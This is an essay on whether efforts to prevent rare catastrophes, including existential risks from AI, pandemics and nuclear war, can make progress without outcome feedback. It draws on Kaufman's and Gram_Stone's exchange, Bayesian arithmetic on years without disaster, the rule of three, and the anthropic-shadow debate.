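# Learning and Progress in Catastrophe Prevention Without Outcome Feedback

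## The objection and the first replies to it

Some efforts to prevent harm can be checked while they are under way. A charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets can count malaria cases where it works, compare them with cases in similar districts without nets, and change its methods if cases do not fall. Other efforts aim to prevent an event that would happen once or never, such as a pandemic that ends civilisation. If the event never happens, the people who worked against it cannot tell whether they prevented it or it was never going to happen, and if it does happen, it is too late for anyone to use the lesson.

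Outcome feedback means observing whether an intervention's intended result occurred, in time to correct later choices. The bed-net charity can get this feedback, but people working to prevent a one-time catastrophe cannot. The feedback objection, raised by some critics, is that work against rare catastrophes therefore deserves less priority.

The dispute has centred on existential risks. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines these as threats that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A collapse from which civilisation never recovered would qualify even if some people survived, but a world war fought with conventional weapons, however horrible, would not, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* keeps the idea and specifies that the potential is for "desirable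 future development".

Arguments for spending money on such risks usually rely on expected value, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An action with a tiny chance of averting an enormous loss can therefore have a higher expected value than one that reliably does a modest amount of good. Much of the feedback objection is doubt about where the probability in this calculation comes from.

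### Kaufman's talk of 2015

Jeff Kaufman's *Why Global Poverty?* (11 August 2015) gives an early and clear version of the objection. It follows the outline of a talk he wrote at two hours' notice for a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good.

Kaufman's argument began with the cost of saving lives. The US Environmental Protection Agency would accept costs of up to $9.1 million to prevent one death, and Britain's National Health Service would pay about $50,000 for a year of healthy life. GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, estimated that bed nets could save a life for about $2,300, a figure Kaufman called very rough. He used it as the standard that any other cause had to beat.

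He then placed existential risks on a continuum. Asteroids are at one end. Astronomers understand them fairly well, governments pay for the cataloguing, and an extra donor adds little. An artificial intelligence that destroys humanity through indifference is at the other end. Few people worked on that problem in 2015 and it received little money. Kaufman counted this in its favour because newcomers have more to do in a neglected field. But he held back because he questioned how anyone would know whether they were making progress.

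Kaufman argued that people succeed when they have good feedback loops and otherwise tend to go off in random directions. Charity is prone to this because the buyer is not the user. A shopper who gets a bad product can complain, go elsewhere or write a bad review, but the recipient of a bad gift may not even know that a gift was due. Kaufman thought charities could get around the problem by bringing recipients into the decisions, giving them money instead of goods, or running experiments that compare different ways of helping.

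None of these applies to the mathematical work on AI risk that Kaufman had in mind. The researchers reason that a safe AI must have certain properties and that certain theorems would help someone build an AI with those properties, so they try to prove the theorems. They may succeed and earn the respect of other mathematicians. But if they misjudged which mathematics would be useful, they have no way to find out. Kaufman wrote that "everything will still seem like it's going well."

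The argument depends mostly on that last step. Many sensible projects have to wait a long time for their final outcome and rely on earlier signs in the meantime. In Kaufman's example, the early signs don't help. The researchers are about as likely to finish a proof and win a colleague's admiration if they chose the wrong theorems as if they chose the right ones, so they can't learn from either sign which they chose, however many proofs they finish.

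The programme behind the example belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. One aim of the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* was to work out how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended even in situations their programmers never envisioned. *Superintelligence Risk Project* (Kaufman, 2017) later reproduced a summary of the case for this work by Daniel Dewey of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. According to the summary, people may be unable to intervene once an advanced system becomes capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even minor ones are likely to be catastrophic, so the account has to come first. Dewey added that the case does not rest on any specific failure, or on a link between a failure and a particular research problem. The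 case therefore still holds if one predicted failure turns out to be imaginary, but critics have no particular prediction to check.

### Three claims inside the objection

Kaufman's argument runs together three claims that can stand or fall separately.

1. Outcomes cannot show whether prevention worked.
2. Without that check, estimates of what prevention achieves, and the methods people use for it, stay poor.
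3. People should therefore favour causes whose results they can check.

Someone could accept the claim about outcomes but reject the claim about methods because they think other evidence serves the same purpose. Someone else could accept both of those claims but reject the claim about priorities because they think the stakes make up for the poor estimates.

A made-up example shows how the claims fit together. Suppose a donor has $1 million. At $2,300 a life, bed nets would save about 435 people. The donor could instead fund a research programme that slightly lowers the probability of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion. If the programme lowers the probability by one in ten million, it saves 800 lives in expectation, more than the nets would. If it lowers the probability by one in a hundred million, it saves only 80. The claim about outcomes is that nobody could observe the difference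 between those two reductions. The claim about methods is that the expert who estimated the reduction has never had such an estimate corrected, so an error of a factor of ten would not be surprising. The claim about priorities is that the donor should therefore buy nets.

The arithmetic alone does not justify preferring the nets, because the estimate could be wrong in either direction. If the true reduction were one in a million, the research would save 8,000 lives in expectation. A critic also needs a reason to think that unchecked estimates usually come out too high, for instance, or a reason to avoid uncertainty for its own sake. Kaufman's remark that people without feedback go in random directions is a start on the first of these, since most random directions lead nowhere useful, but he did not develop it.

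He also did not demand a controlled trial of everything. Elsewhere in the talk he endorsed recruiting more people into effective altruism, though he admitted that it is hard to tell what made a given person join. He thought the feedback on recruiting was limited but good enough to allow progress, and he tried to devote half of his own effort to it. He was treating feedback as a matter of degree, and he thought the mathematical work had almost none.

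### The reply of 2016

*On 'Why Global Poverty?' and Arguments from Unobservable Impacts* (Gram_Stone, 2016) is the fullest early reply. Its pseudonymous author posted it on 13 February to LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI.

Gram_Stone split Kaufman's question, "how do you know if you're making progress?", into two. The first is whether people can observe the consequences of their actions and correct course. For existential risks, Gram_Stone answered no, "at least in the traditional sense of an experiment". The second is whether people can have confidence in the effects of their actions without observing them. Gram_Stone argued that this may still be possible, because people also reach true beliefs by reasoning from what they already know, so estimates of whether prevention worked need not be worthless.

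The post's real-life example does little to support its argument. Gram_Stone argued that the founders of the Against Malaria Foundation committed themselves to bed nets before they had seen the nets work. Twelve days later Gram_Stone reposted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter pointed out that by 2004 there was already a large body of evidence about nets, so the founders were relying on feedback that other people had collected. Aid organisations commonly test an intervention in randomised trials and then roll it out widely without further trials, apart from some cheap proxy measures. Gram_Stone replied in another comment that whoever took nets to the first village presumably had only reasoning to go on. That may be so, but the people who ran the first trial risked little and soon learned the result. Their reasoning had to be good enough to pick something worth testing,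 whereas people trying to prevent a one-time catastrophe have to act on their reasoning without a test.

The post also contains two thought experiments. In one, an authoritarian regime reads its citizens' minds and locks every effective altruist in an underground chamber. The prisoners receive a small income, which they may give away as they please, but they will never learn what their donations did. Gram_Stone bets that they would make their best guess and give, rather than declare themselves unable to choose.

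That seems right, and it refutes an extreme form of the claim about methods, that people without feedback have no grounds for choosing at all. A moderate form survives because, as the same commenter noted, the prisoners can guess well because they know the results of past trials. Prisoners choosing among plans for controlling a technology that nobody had yet built would have much less to draw on. The case also doesn't bear on the claim about priorities, because the prisoners can't check any of their options and so never have to choose between a cause with feedback and one without it.

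Gram_Stone acknowledged that real donors do face that choice, and addressed it in the other thought experiment. A driver on a remote road sees a man with a flat tyre. The driver has a spare, knows how to fit it, and can try again if the first attempt fails. Further down the road, somebody is lying motionless. There is no phone service, an ambulance would take hours, and the driver has no medical training. Gram_Stone would go to the person on the ground despite the uncertainty, because saving a life matters so much more than changing a tyre.

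If the claim about priorities is that checkable work always comes first, this example defeats it. If, for illustration, saving the life is worth 10,000 times as much as changing the tyre, and the driver is certain to succeed with the tyre, then any chance of saving the life better than one in 10,000 has the higher expected value. Gram_Stone concludes something milder than the example would allow, that a bias towards predictable interventions should not "completely dominate" the decision, so the bias could still count for something.

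The numbers leave out the chance that the driver makes things worse. If an untrained rescuer is as likely to kill the person by moving them as to save them, the attempt has an expected value of zero however much a life is worth, and the driver should change the tyre. Gram_Stone rules out plans that will obviously fail, such as setting the patient on fire, but the claim about methods concerns plans that look sensible and do harm or do nothing. The roadside example does not refute that claim. It also includes feedback that the mathematicians in Kaufman's talk did not have. The driver walks over and learns more, and Gram_Stone counts this as a reason to go, since the person may need only simple help or may be fine.

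In the forum comments, Gram_Stone also argued that the impossibility of testing is a reason to take existential risks more seriously, "for its difficulty". This is unconvincing as it stands, because difficulty usually lowers what a donation can achieve. A better argument follows, which is that if humanity declines every precaution it cannot test, it will die of the first existential risk that requires an untestable precaution, and its donors will have believed throughout that they were acting virtuously. Gram_Stone suspected that some of the reluctance to fund such work was ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones.

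The post ends with the recommendation that people who are confused about how to judge work on existential risk should study that question, since the answer would be so valuable. Gram_Stone suggested that Kaufman's talk, read properly, was an argument for research into existential risk strategy.

### What Kaufman kept and withdrew

Kaufman spent most of July 2017 interviewing researchers about AI risk. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) reports that Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI, thought safety work should also be worth doing as ordinary machine-learning research, partly because this gives it an empirical feedback loop. Kaufman noted that this closely matched his own thinking in 2015. He also reported that Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried that people concerned with AI risk were making self-consistent deductions that nobody verified in the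 world. Littman argued that since nobody could tell whether this was progress, it probably was not.

Littman's inference goes further than the talk did. If nobody can tell whether a line of work is progress, the natural response is to keep one's earlier opinion of it. To conclude that it probably is not progress, one must already believe that most untested theory in an engineering field produces nothing useful. Kaufman believed something close to that, mostly because of his experience with academic papers in computer science. Even so, he ended the project undecided about whether AI risk should have high priority.

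Five years later, Kaufman (2022) reviewed the talk passage by passage in *Revisiting "Why Global Poverty"*. He explained that the complaint about feedback was aimed mainly at MIRI's approach and came about a year before the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he said had an enormous impact on the field. He still valued work that rests on empirical feedback. He also kept a distinction he credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt between "Phase 1" work, which explores options, evaluates them or builds capacity, and "Phase 2" work, which improves the world more directly. Distributing bed nets, detecting outbreaks and preventing the illicit synthesis of hazardous DNA are all Phase 2 work. He remained wary of putting too much into Phase 1.

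He also withdrew two other claims. In 2015 he had trusted governments to deal with the well-understood risks, but by 2022 he trusted them far less, partly because a country that prevents a catastrophe also benefits people in other countries, and partly because he had watched governments respond to a pandemic. He had also said that he knew of no good candidates among risks that were neglected but still open to progress, and he now thought that passage was mostly wrong. He wrote that Phase 1 research could fix ignorance about where to work, and would probably have found Phase 2 projects better than the best ones in global poverty. Gram_Stone had recommended something close to this in 2016.

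Kaufman did not tell donors to move their money, because in 2022 he thought the solid projects were limited more by a lack of people and time to grow than by a lack of funds. But he thought someone choosing a job would likely do more good working on existential risk than on global poverty, depending on personal fit.

Kaufman never took back his worry about untested reasoning, but he stopped using it against a whole cause and began using it as a standard for choosing projects within that cause. Even the projects he came to favour only partly meet that standard. A team that detects outbreaks can measure how fast it detects them and improve, but it cannot observe whether it averted a pandemic that would have ended civilisation. The claim about outcomes therefore holds for this team as it did for the mathematicians.

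### The opposite lesson from the same fact

Thirteen years before Kaufman's talk, Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. People learned to cope with dangerous animals, poisonous foods, epidemics, car accidents and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal through trial and error, because these things happened many times. With existential risks, Bostrom wrote, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Waiting to see what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work when nobody recovers. Bostrom concluded that humanity must act in advance, which takes foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to bear the moral and economic burdens of preventive action.

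Kaufman took the lack of feedback as a reason to put money elsewhere, while Bostrom concluded that people should act before the evidence arrives. They disagree less about the lack of feedback than about how well people can foresee threats and remedies without it. Bostrom's argument shows that waiting is a bad plan, but acting early is better only if people's foresight is good enough without correction, which Kaufman doubted.

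Bostrom's paper contains material for both sides. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because people have to decide using the best probabilities they have. People can answer that sort of question from physics, without experimenting on a planet. But the paper also lists ways in which humanity might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. Deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology comes first, ahead of nuclear war. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity unknowingly lives comes third, ahead of badly programmed superintelligence and engineered pathogens. Bostrom offered the ranking as a basis for discussion, without making firm claims for it. Nothing that has happened since 2002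 has settled whether the order was right, and human extinction, which would come closest to settling it, would leave nobody to correct the ranking.

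## What years without a catastrophe can show

A year without a catastrophe is slightly more probable if a prevention programme works than if it doesn't, so each such year is some evidence that the programme works. The claim that outcomes cannot show whether prevention worked is therefore false if taken literally. But the strength of this evidence depends on how likely the catastrophe was without the programme, and for rare catastrophes it is very weak.

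The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is on one hypothesis than on another. An observer multiplies their earlier odds on a hypothesis by this ratio to get their new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### A halved risk in one world

Suppose a civilisation faces a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. It starts a programme that an observer thinks is equally likely to halve the risk or do nothing. Fifty years then pass without a catastrophe. The probability of this was 60.5% (0.99^50) if the programme did nothing and 77.8% (0.995^50) if it halved the risk. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.29, which raises the observer's confidence that the programme works from 50% to 56%.

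| Quiet years | Probability at 1% a year | Probability at 0.5% a year | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the halving, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 95.1% | 1.05 | 51% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 77.8% | 1.29 | 56% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 60.6% | 1.65 | 62% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 36.7% | 2.74 | 73% |
| 595 | 0.3% | 5.1% | 20 | 95% |

The observer needs about 595 years in a row without a catastrophe to reach a ratio of 20, which is enough to make them 95% confident that the programme works. Even if it does work, the chance of a run that long is only about 5%.

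A catastrophe would not settle whether the programme had halved the risk either, even if someone survived to consider the evidence. In any given year, a catastrophe is twice as probable without the halving as with it, so observing one would halve the odds that the programme had worked. If it struck in the fifty-first year, the observer's confidence would fall from 56% to 39%, a larger change than the fifty quiet years produced.

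Even a programme that removed the risk altogether would give the observer little more evidence. Fifty quiet years would then be certain instead of 60.5% probable, which gives a ratio of 1.65 and a confidence of 62%. The ratio is low because fifty quiet years were likely even without the programme. If the risk had started at 10% a year and the programme might have halved it to 5%, the same fifty years would give a ratio of about 15. Outcomes can therefore be good evidence about prevention when people had strong reason to expect the disaster within the period.

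The observer in the example also knew the risk before the programme began, which real observers usually don't. Suppose the observer also has to consider that the risk was 0.5% all along and the programme did nothing. Quiet years are exactly as probable on this hypothesis as on the hypothesis that the programme halved a risk of 1%, so the likelihood ratio between the two stays at 1 however many quiet years pass. A long enough quiet record can show that a risk is low, but showing that the programme lowered it also requires a record from before the programme or from a comparable place without it.

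### The rule of three

People often ask how high the risk could be, given that no catastrophe has happened. A common shortcut is the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from the same arithmetic as the table. If the probability of an event in each trial is *p*, the probability of no events in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

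No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Counting each of the 81 years to 2026 as a trial, the rule puts the upper bound on the annual risk at 3/81, or about 3.7%. A risk that high would still make nuclear war about 98% likely over the next century. The record is also compatible with a risk of 0.01% a year, which would make nuclear war about 1% likely over a century. It is strong evidence against a risk as high as 10% a year, since the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would then have been about one in 5,000.

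The bound means that if the risk had been above 3.7%, a record this quiet would have had less than a 5% chance. It doesn't mean that the risk has a 95% probability of being below 3.7%. Someone who wants a probability for the risk itself has to combine the record with what they believed beforehand, as the observer in the made-up example did.

The calculation also assumes that the risk was the same every year and that the years were independent. Neither assumption fits the nuclear case well. Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and arsenals, alliances and warning systems have changed many times since.

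When the risk varies from year to year, a quiet record limits only the sum of the yearly risks, which can be no higher than about 3 at the same 95% level. It doesn't show how that total was spread over the years. Suppose the risk of nuclear war was 0.1% a year for 71 years and then 5% a year for the last ten. The chance of a quiet record would have been 56%, compared with 44% if the risk had been 1% throughout. The record therefore slightly favours the first history, although its risk in the last ten years is five times as high. Forecasting next year's risk from past years requires a separate reason to think that next year will resemble them.

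Years are not independent trials when the same conditions carry over from one to the next. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each period's military arrangement either always leads to war or never does, and that the world has had four arrangements since 1945. The record then contains four trials instead of 81, and the exact 95% upper bound on the share of arrangements that lead to war is 53%. Survivors could feel quite safe under the present arrangement, because it has already lasted, but know almost nothing about the next one. Near misses during the 81 years are also evidence, but a count of wars omits them.

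### Many sites and many children

Evidence accumulates much faster if the same hazard exists in many places. Suppose there are 1,000 chemical plants, each with a 1% annual risk of a serious explosion, and a safety programme may have halved the risk at all of them. About ten plants a year will explode if the programme does nothing and about five if it works. If ten explode over two years, which is the expected number if the programme works, the likelihood ratio in favour of the halving is 22. If fifteen explode over three years, it is about 104. Comparable evidence took six centuries in the single world, even though the annual risk and the size of the effect were the same as at each plant.

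The owner of the plants can also solve the problem of the unknown starting risk by introducing the programme at 500 plants chosen at random and leaving the others as they were. If the first 500 then have half as many explosions, the owner can rule out that the plants were always that safe.

This works only if the plants fail independently. If they all run the same control software, a flaw in it could make every plant explode on the same day. For that flaw, the 1,000 plants are a single trial. Their owner could have excellent statistics on ordinary explosions but no outcome evidence about a failure that would destroy all the plants at once.

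Bed nets resemble the separate plants. Suppose, with invented figures, that malaria kills ten in every 1,000 children without nets each year and eight in every 1,000 with them. Nets then save two children a year in a group of 1,000, but nobody can find out which two. A charity doesn't need to know, because it can learn whether nets are worth handing out in similar places by comparing enough children with and without them.

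The feedback objection therefore has to be that catastrophe prevention lacks enough separate cases to count, since bed-net donors don't know whether a particular net saved anyone either. They do know how often nets save someone, whereas a person who works to prevent a civilisation-ending pandemic has only one civilisation to observe.

People partly choose which type an intervention belongs to. A treaty that bans research on a certain kind of engineered pathogen may be the only one of its kind, but it is also one of many arms-control treaties, and people can count how often governments break those. A wider class includes more cases, but they resemble the treaty less. Anyone who uses the wider class has to judge that the other treaties are similar in the ways that matter, and the outcomes of those treaties don't show whether that judgement is right.

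### Questions that would take too many trials

This difficulty is much older than the dispute about existential risk. In *Science and trans-science*, Alvin Weinberg (1972) called questions of fact "trans-scientific" if they can be stated in the language of science but science cannot answer them.

One of Weinberg's examples concerned radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of spontaneous mutation in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, about the yearly dose accepted by the bodies that set safety standards, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting so small an increase directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95% confidence, or 195 million at 60%. Weinberg added that no finite experiment could prove a substance or dose completely harmless.

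His other main example was a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor. Engineers could estimate its probability by listing the sequences of component failures that would cause it and combining the components' known failure rates. The estimate might be one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted such figures, partly because they were so small and partly because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail. To measure the rate directly, he wrote, someone would have to build perhaps 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years.

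Even that would not be enough, because it would amount to only ten million reactor-years. At the estimated rate, operators would expect one accident in that time and have a 37% chance of seeing none. By the rule of three, they would need about 30 million reactor-years without an accident to put the upper bound on the rate at one in ten million. The direct test would also not show whether a particular safety measure had lowered the rate.

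Engineers usually design conservatively when they are unsure, and Weinberg did not conclude that society should leave such technologies alone. He thought formal hearings, in which experts on both sides face questions, were the best way to handle the questions scientists could not answer. Hearings can expose a bad argument, but they don't provide the evidence that the missing trials would have.

A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that the institutions of science are inherently unable to answer with questions that are unanswerable only because of the present state of knowledge. Better biology might settle the effect of low doses without 8 billion mice, and better engineering might uncover a failure that an earlier analysis missed. But no advance in science will supply the thousand comparable civilisations needed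 for a direct trial of a plan to save civilisation.

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than existing traffic. Americans died in traffic at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to drive 3 divided by that rate, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any that Kalra and Paddock knew of, would take 12.5 years to cover the distance, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

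The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they assume that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If the cars' true death rate were 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet around 500 years. If the rate were only 5% lower, the test would need 215 billion miles. The death rate for human drivers would also change during the test, as the American rate did between 1994 and 2013, when it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles.

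Demonstrating safety takes far fewer miles for more common events. Showing that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the reported rate for human drivers would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, and showing the same for crashes of all kinds would take 1.6 million miles without a crash. But a car that avoids minor crashes may not avoid fatal ones at the same rate, so a developer who relies on the smaller numbers is assuming that the two are connected.

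Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe through test-driving alone before selling them. They recommended simulations, other kinds of testing, limited pilot schemes and regulations that officials would revise as evidence came in. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) said it might not be possible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many of them were already on the road.

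That is a serious problem for a regulator, but a milder one than the feedback objection describes. The miles accumulate as fleets grow, the other cars and the investigators are still there after a fatal crash, and engineers can correct a fault once they find it. With a single civilisation, the only trials are successive years, and spending more money doesn't make them arrive any faster.

### The anthropic shadow

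All of these calculations take the record of years without a catastrophe at face value. Some philosophers and scientists have argued that this record deserves less trust, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to count it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, developed the argument as it applies to natural disasters. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the possible histories that nobody could look back on. Its supposed effect on estimates is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some observers survive to see the evidence.

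Their central example is a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years and that humanity would have a 10% chance of surviving. Imagine 2,000 planets like Earth. About 1,000 have an eruption, and 100 of those are still inhabited afterwards. Together with the 1,000 that have no eruption, that leaves 1,100 inhabited planets. The inhabitants of only 100 of them, or 9.1%, can find an eruption in their geological record. The true chance of an eruption was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high.

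The gap widens as the disaster gets deadlier. If nobody ever survived an eruption, none of the inhabited planets would have one in its record, whether eruptions were common or rare. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to wipe out humanity.

They thought the bias affected estimates of asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares, to the extent that scientists rely on traces left on Earth. Evidence that doesn't depend on Earth's history can avoid the bias. For example, telescopes can find asteroids that have yet to hit anything, and knowledge of the stars near the Sun helps scientists estimate the risk that a passing star will pull Earth out of its orbit.

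Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) had earlier applied similar reasoning to cosmic disasters, prompted partly by fears that a particle collider might set one off. They argued that Earth's survival for billions of years doesn't show that such disasters are rare, because any observers would find themselves on a planet that had lasted long enough to produce them, even if disasters destroyed most planets quickly. They instead based their estimate on when Earth formed. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, so Earth's fairly late formation is evidence that disasters are rare.

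### Thomas's reply

Objections to the anthropic shadow, including Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), circulated on effective altruism forums for some time. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) is the fullest objection. In it, the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that the shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk.

His main point is that the shadow argument leaves out the fact of survival as evidence. People know that they have survived as well as how many disasters are in their past, and long survival is more probable if disasters are rare. The example of the planets above shows why survivors should expect to see fewer eruptions than the true chance would suggest, but not what they should conclude from the number they see.

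Suppose people look back over eleven periods of a million years each and find exactly one eruption. They know that the chance of surviving an eruption is 10%, and they want to decide whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. In Ćirković and colleagues' example, survivors would expect to find one eruption in eleven periods if the true chance were 1 in 2.

If these people take their survival for granted, the record favours the higher risk. Among those who survive eleven periods, finding exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as probable if the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 as it is if the chance is 1 in 11. But surviving all eleven periods is about 281 times as probable at the lower risk. Taken together, the evidence favours the lower risk by 281 divided by 3.9, or about 72 to 1.

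One head in eleven coin tosses would give the same odds, 72 to 1, in favour of a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin. The 10% chance of surviving the one eruption cancels because it appears in the calculation for both hypotheses. Thomas shows that, in general, once people know how many eruptions there were, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that none was fatal. A long record therefore supports a rate close to the observed frequency. He thinks the factor of 5.5 comes from neglecting the base rate, a mistake much like a doctor's when interpreting a test result without considering how common the disease is.

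The calculation treats an eruption like a coin toss, and a defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that nobody's existence depends on a coin toss. Thomas answers with a thought experiment about Jill, a Martian who studies Earth and whose own planet has no risk of extinction. She could have found that an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, but she finds that people have survived and learns how many eruptions they lived through. She can use that record as ordinary evidence. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why either of them should learn anything about volcanoes from that.

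He also explains why survivorship bias is a misleading comparison. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who follow a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has died of a heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because the researcher would have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten people on the diet at random when they were young and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Whether a filter makes evidence worthless depends on how the sample was selected, not merely on the fact that the researcher could only have met survivors.

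The most disputable step in Thomas's argument concerns the number of people. An eruption that ends humanity also reduces how many people ever live, which a coin toss normally doesn't. Suppose someone knows only that they are a person in a world of either 10 people or 100. Learning that they are one particular person favours the smaller world by about ten to one, because their chance of being that person is 1 in 10 there and 1 in 100 in the larger world. This kind of reasoning can raise the probability of histories that end early. Thomas avoids it by holding that people should match their expectations to known chances in ordinary situations, and should not abandon that rule to fit the strange case of someone who has no idea who they are. He accepts that other philosophers dispute this.

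The dispute affects his conclusion less than it might seem. Eli Rose's forum post *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) drew attention to the paper, and a commenter called trammell tested the argument on a world that lasts at most two years. The chance of extinction at the end of the first year is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 10, and both values are equally likely beforehand. Someone alive in the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%. Trammell got this answer under both leading principles for reasoning about one's place among observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from the observers in their world. The self-indication assumption also gives more weight to worlds with more observers.

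Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that the principles give slightly different results in an example with two planets, 38.5% under the self-sampling assumption and 35.7% under the self-indication assumption. Trammell replied that the difference comes from a separate argument about how long humanity is likely to last, and that survival is still evidence against the higher risk on both principles. Finnveden found this convincing. He thought something like the original shadow might remain if people compared themselves only with others living at the same stage of a civilisation's history, but he called that comparison "pretty wild" and did not see an argument for it in the 2010 paper.

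### Reading a quiet record on each view

The two views lead to different bounds when the disaster could have killed everyone. On Thomas's view, the bound of 3.7% a year from 81 years without nuclear war holds however deadly such a war would be. A defender of the shadow would take humanity's survival as given and ask what the absence of war adds. The bound would then rise only to about 4.1% if humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a nuclear war, but to about 28% if the chance were 10%. If a nuclear war were certain to kill everyone, the years without one would set no bound.

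Thomas's argument is stronger. The shadow argument is right about what survivors will find in their past, but people reading a record need to reason in the other direction, from what they find to the risk. Given the 4.1% figure, even someone who still believes in the shadow should give it little weight for disasters that would probably leave survivors.

The dispute matters most for natural risks, where the record is long. Thomas discusses a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall, based on the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. Surviving that long is about a million times as likely if the extinction risk is one in 100 million a year as if it is seven in 100,000. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worried that humans may have needed a very long time to become able to study their past, in which case any humans who studied it would find a long past.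 Thomas replies that having lasted that long is still evidence of a low risk. If he is right, the rule of three limits natural extinction risk to about 0.0015% a year, assuming that the risk has been steady.

Thomas's reply to Tegmark and Bostrom is similar. Their method implies, with 95% confidence, that the typical time between cosmic disasters is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas applies the ordinary calculation to the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang and gets a more reassuring result of at least 4.5 billion years.

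Years without a catastrophe are much less reassuring about dangers that people created recently. If a technology has existed for ten years without a catastrophe, the upper bound on its annual risk is about 26%, even if that risk has been constant and no observation selection effect distorts the record. If the technology is also becoming more powerful each year, the early years may provide little evidence about the risk in the next one.

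## Near misses, smaller events and tests of parts

Most catastrophes would have earlier stages, and some of those stages happen often enough to be counted. A nuclear war could begin with a false alarm, and a reactor usually loses several safety systems before its core melts. A precursor is an observable event that must happen, or often happens, as a catastrophe develops. A near miss is a precursor that came close to leading to a catastrophe.

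If every route to the catastrophe passes through one of the precursors on a list, then

annual risk = sum over precursors of (frequency per year × chance that the precursor leads to catastrophe).

Strictly, this gives the expected number of catastrophes per year, but for small risks that is almost the same as the probability of one.

Suppose a country's warning system wrongly reports a nuclear attack once a year, and each false alarm has a 0.4% chance of escalating into war. The annual risk of war from false alarms is then 0.4%. Engineers replace the sensors, and false alarms fall to one every four years, which lowers that risk to 0.1%. Over twenty years, observers should see about 5 false alarms instead of about 20. Exactly 5 in that time are about 3,200 times as probable at the new rate as at the old one. Twenty years without a war are only 1.06 times as probable at the lower risk, so the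 number of false alarms is far better evidence of the improvement than the absence of war.

But the count of alarms shows only how often they happen. The risk has fallen to 0.1% a year only if each alarm still has a 0.4% chance of escalating. Officers who rarely see a false alarm may be quicker to believe the next one, which would raise that chance. If it rose to 1.6%, the risk would be back at 0.4% a year, even though alarms were still as infrequent.

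The count of alarms can't establish the 0.4% either. If none of twenty alarms has led to war, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the chance of escalation at about 15%, and it would take about 750 harmless alarms to lower the bound to 0.4%. Analysts therefore usually divide the escalation into further steps. Perhaps the duty officer passes on one false alarm in five, a commander believes one in ten of those, and a head of government orders an attack in one in five of the remaining cases. Multiplying the three gives 0.4%. Exercises can test the duty officer, and to some extent the commander, but nobody can realistically test the head of government. The one in five for the head of government therefore remains a judgement, and an error in it changes the whole estimate proportionally.

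### How engineers estimate the risk of a meltdown

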